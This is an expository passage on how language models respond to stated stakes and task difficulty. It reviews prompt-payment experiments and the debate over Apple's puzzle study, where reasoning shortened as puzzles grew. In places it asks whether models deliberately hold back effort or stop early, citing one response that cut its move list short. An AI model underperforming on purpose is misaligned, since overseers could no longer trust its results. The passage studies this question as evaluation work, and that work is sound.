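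How effort responds to difficulty is less clear. Models write more on problems that take people longer. But Sun and colleagues compare the effort setting to a fixed multiplier on computation, because it increased the amount used on easy tasks too. Harder problems may also simply need more text. Changing the stakes while keeping the problem the same is a cleaner test.

### Stakes and incentives in prompts

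People often work harder when more depends on the result, as the American students did when they stood to lose money. Users of language models have offered them tips since at least 2023, when a social media post suggested that this improves the response. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested the idea on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with prompts that offered between $1 and $1,000 "for a perfect response".

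In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of this kind with recent models. They gave 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and copying out distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times under five prompts.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
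|---|---|
| Neutral | 68.5% |
| No payment | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no payment | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |

With 3,680 runs per prompt, an average gain of more than about three points would probably have shown up. The effects on individual models and tasks were mostly small, and some were positive and others negative, as would be expected from chance. Promising money in the prompt therefore doesn't seem to make these models more accurate on these tasks.

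Belotti and colleagues conclude that models "have no effort margin to adjust" and always work at the maximum their architecture allows. This conclusion is too strong, because the number of tokens a model writes depends on the effort setting and the wording of the prompt. The prompt comparison also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models wrote more when promised money.

The test conditions made extra effort hard to detect. Average accuracy was already 90 percent or more on four of the eight tasks. Models with an adjustable reasoning budget ran at high effort, but their reasoning and answer together were limited to 2,048 tokens, and responses over the limit counted as wrong. The limit may well have caused some of the failures on the hardest task, small sudoku puzzles. This resembles the high-effort, small-budget combination in the invented example, where more effort could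 hardly have raised the score. Even the neutral prompt asked the model to try, because every prompt included an instruction to be as accurate as possible.

The models may also have had no reason to treat the promise as real, since nobody was going to pay them. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which tests how models use manipulation in six tasks, found that incentives seemed to have no effect when the prompt only stated them. Incentives that were part of the task's scoring, such as an expected penalty in a bargaining game, did affect behaviour. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) looked for stakes that might matter more to a model than money. Models were told that a gamble's outcome would determine how many extra processor cores the recipient got, or how strongly its later responses would be steered towards being helpful. That study measures willingness to take risks, but the same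 stakes could be used with tasks that have right answers.

Stakes can change a model's behaviour for reasons other than effort. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in games between models by the same number, which changes the units but not the best strategy. Cooperation shifted by as much as 0.636 for Grok, and the five models often moved in opposite directions. Much of the change came when the payoffs shrank to amounts that no person would find meaningfully different. The models were apparently responding to the numbers themselves, and a shift in cooperation doesn't show that a model thought harder.

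Larger stakes can even make performance worse. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored how consistent models' economic choices were, with 1 meaning perfectly consistent. Removing the promise of payment lowered GPT's score by only 0.004. Multiplying the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000 lowered Qwen's score substantially. If Qwen had put in more effort as the stakes grew, its choices would probably have become more consistent.

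A better test of whether effort responds to stakes would keep the crossed design and add stakes as a third factor. The evaluator needs tasks that the model solves about half the time, a medium effort level and a budget that truncates few runs, so that extra work can improve accuracy. The stated stakes should be true, for example that a pharmacist will use one set of dose calculations and that another set is practice. Each version needs several wordings, and irrelevant sentences of the same length for comparison, to rule out effects of wording alone. The evaluator can then compare tokens, checks, voluntary stops and accuracy.

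If the model checks its work more and solves more of the high-stakes problems within the same limits, it wasn't trying as hard as it could on the practice problems. If nothing changes, the result will be as ambiguous as the flat scores in Shanghai. The model may be unable to adjust its effort to the stakes, it may not believe the stakes are real, or it may already be working as hard as it can on the practice problems.

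## A disputed result: models that wrote less as puzzles got harder

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models wrote more as puzzles got harder, but only up to a point. Near the size at which the models stopped solving the puzzles, their reasoning got shorter, although they had most of their token budget left. The models may have given up, or they may have lacked the ability to solve the puzzles. Critics replied that some of the puzzles needed more text than the models could write and that others had no solution.

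### The puzzles and the finding

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $N$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg is free for temporary use.
- In Checker Jumping, $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between them, and the two colours have to change sides by sliding and jumping.
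- In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens per response. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort. They collected 25 responses per model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one wrong move made the whole response a failure.

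Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle beyond some size. Near that point, reasoning length dropped most for o3-mini, at both effort levels, and less for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a basic limit in how they scale their thinking with difficulty.

Commentators disagreed about the cause. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the result as evidence that the models can't reason reliably beyond what their training covered. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison thought the models ran out of output tokens on the larger puzzles. Dubach, in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, reports a third view, that the models decline to write out hundreds of steps.

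### How many disks fit in the limit

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it contains many mistakes. Several of its arguments can still be checked, starting with the one about length.

A Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, which gives these lengths for one complete list:

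| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

With 13 disks or more, no model could have written the answer within the token limit, so those failures don't measure ability or effort. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised version of their paper. With 12 disks, the list of moves fits within the limit once but not twice. The prompt told models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, and a model that did this and then repeated the list as its answer would have needed about 82,000 tokens. The limit may therefore explain some failures at 12 disks.

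The output limit can't explain the collapse, which began at 7 or 8 disks. At 8 disks, a model could have written the full list of moves 25 times within the limit. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, when the list was only about 500 tokens long. On the other puzzles, accuracy collapsed at even shorter solution lengths. Models failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, and at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

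Lawsen's first version assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves after every move. Under that assumption, 6 disks take about 20,000 tokens and 7 take about 81,000, so models would reach the token limit just where their accuracy collapsed. Commenters pointed out that models don't write this way. Lawsen corrected the calculation and accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit.

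Later experiments support this. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) reran the puzzle with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models under a limit of only 30,000 tokens. The limit did not cut off any responses, but success fell to nearly zero within 8 disks, though they ran each condition only once. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and gave it the resulting position before asking for more. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks.

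### Whether the models gave up

Lawsen also argues that models stop by choice. The evidence is a response posted online, in which a model breaks off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". Scoring that response as a reasoning failure would be a mistake, but one response doesn't show how often this happens, or whether it happens at 8 disks.

In the simulator's records, a model that gives up partway leaves a list of correct moves that ends too soon, while a model that makes a mistake leaves a wrong move. Stopping short therefore can't explain the early wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues describe.

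Low effort could still have caused the mistakes, if a model stopped tracking the disks' positions and wrote the moves from habit. Consistent with this, Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. We would expect the first errors at about the same move if it had been equally careful on both. The shorter reasoning on the largest puzzles might have made it less careful, but a larger puzzle may also be harder to track from the start.

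The drop in reasoning is hard to interpret because the Apple study counted only the tokens in the reasoning, not those in the answer. According to Lawsen, commenters noticed that on large puzzles the models skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the final list. The study's count includes 31 moves that a model works through in its reasoning before copying them into its answer, but omits 1,023 moves that it writes only in the answer. Total output could therefore have risen while the measured reasoning fell, so an evaluator should ask for both the reasoning and answer token counts.

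Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found a similar drop when they asked for only a few moves at a time. Gemini's tokens per request rose with the number of disks, then fell once the puzzle was too hard for it. They suggest that the model implicitly recognises when a task is hopeless and stops putting effort into it. This is better evidence of giving up, because the model never had to write a long answer. But each run ended at the first wrong move, so runs on the largest puzzles consisted mostly of requests for early moves, which may need less thought.

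In another condition, two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves. They kept using many tokens on large puzzles but did worse than one copy. They began to struggle at 4 disks, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

A direct test would take the 8-disk responses with short reasoning, raise the effort or ask the model to continue, and see whether accuracy recovers. The crossed design would show whether the token limit interfered. The Apple study contains a small part of this test. In it, o3-mini's reasoning shrank at high effort as well as at medium, which counts somewhat against the idea that the models could have succeeded by trying harder.

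### River crossings with no solution

Some of the original River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but not for six or more. The Apple study included puzzles with this boat and six or more pairs, and scored every response to them as a failure. Lawsen is right that these scores are meaningless, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles from the revised version.

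Lawsen goes further and says that the models received zeros for correctly recognising that there was no solution. The comment gives no example of this, and models often don't recognise it. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about steel beams, some with physically impossible loads. When Claude Opus 5 had to give a full answer, it rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main set. On a new set, it rejected every impossible design when the only question was whether the load was feasible. An evaluator who includes an impossible puzzle should therefore also ask separately whether it has a solution. Otherwise, a short response could mean either that the model gave up or that it recognised the puzzle was impossible.

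The impossible puzzles don't explain the failures with three pairs. In one transcript with only two pairs, Claude rejected several legal opening moves as violations, then accepted a plan whose third move broke the rule. It wrote at length and was plainly working on the puzzle, so it seems to have failed because it lacked the ability.

Not all reasoning models had that inability. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. It had little trouble when the boat held two people, though those puzzles are solvable only with three pairs or fewer. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These take 197 trips, but the trips are repetitive: two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is over. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty,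 so a fall in reasoning length as that number rises does not necessarily mean that a model reasoned less on harder puzzles.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm figure. The models could evidently produce the method, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model can write the program from memory. Working through hundreds of moves without running the program is a different task. A fairer comparison would use 8 to 10 disks, where both the program and the full list of moves fit within the output limit.

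Shojaee and colleagues tested the same distinction by putting the method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Together, the two results suggest that the models had the method but could not carry out a long sequence of moves without an error.

As with the move puzzles in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a steady rate of slips could account for much of the fall. If each move is right with probability $p$, a model solves $N$ disks with probability

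$$p^{\,2^N-1}.$$

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of puzzles with 8 disks, which corresponds to a per-move accuracy $p$ of about 99.3 percent. The same $p$ gives a success rate of 43 percent with 7 disks and only 3 percent with 9, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a 3 percent success rate would have a more than 40 percent chance of failing all 25 of 25 attempts, so R1's collapse at 9 disks can be explained without any loss of effort.

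Shojaee and colleagues reply that random token selection did not cause the collapse, because R1 still collapsed when it always took the highest-scoring token. That rules out randomness but not other sources of error, since the highest-scoring token can be wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether length alone lowers accuracy. They kept the puzzle at 10 disks, supplied a simple rule for each move, and asked Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models for only the first $c$ moves. Accuracy still fell as $c$ grew. A constant slip rate did not fit well, because accuracy stayed high for longer and then dropped faster. They propose that small errors in how the network weighs earlier tokens add up until one of them changes the output. In one simple case, their formula for accuracy is

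$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ measures the noise in the network. With $r = 0.000025$, accuracy is 98 percent for 100 moves, 63 percent for 200 and 22 percent for 400. The good fit doesn't prove that this is the mechanism, and the experiment didn't vary effort, but it does show that accuracy can collapse without the puzzle getting any larger.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond some puzzle size, often by more than 50 percent. They interpret a sharp drop as a sign that models rely on pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also give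 the formula for a constant chance of error at each move, which predicts a sharp drop in the Tower of Hanoi however a model reasons. The models they tested are older than the GPT-6 generation, so the results don't show where current models would fail.

Models can solve much longer puzzles when software divides the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The software handled each move in a separate call and collected repeated answers until one led by a set number of votes. If a model gets a move wrong 8 percent of the time, always with the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about 0.07 percent.

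Voting fails when a model is usually wrong about a particular step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checker Jumping, even when the prompt included the strategy. When copying out a long row of same-coloured checkers, OpenAI's o4-mini tended to drop one and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Both models were wrong more than half the time on the hardest steps, so taking more votes only reinforced the mistake. This is a narrow lack of ability that has little to do with planning.

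Pushkin and Abbé got around the problem by having the models predict eight moves ahead and combining predictions that started from different positions. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76 percent, using about 7 million tokens per solution. GPT-5.2, at low effort, solved 80 percent of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. The software decided how many calls to make and when to check a step, so these gains come from greater opportunity and don't show that the models held back effort when working alone.
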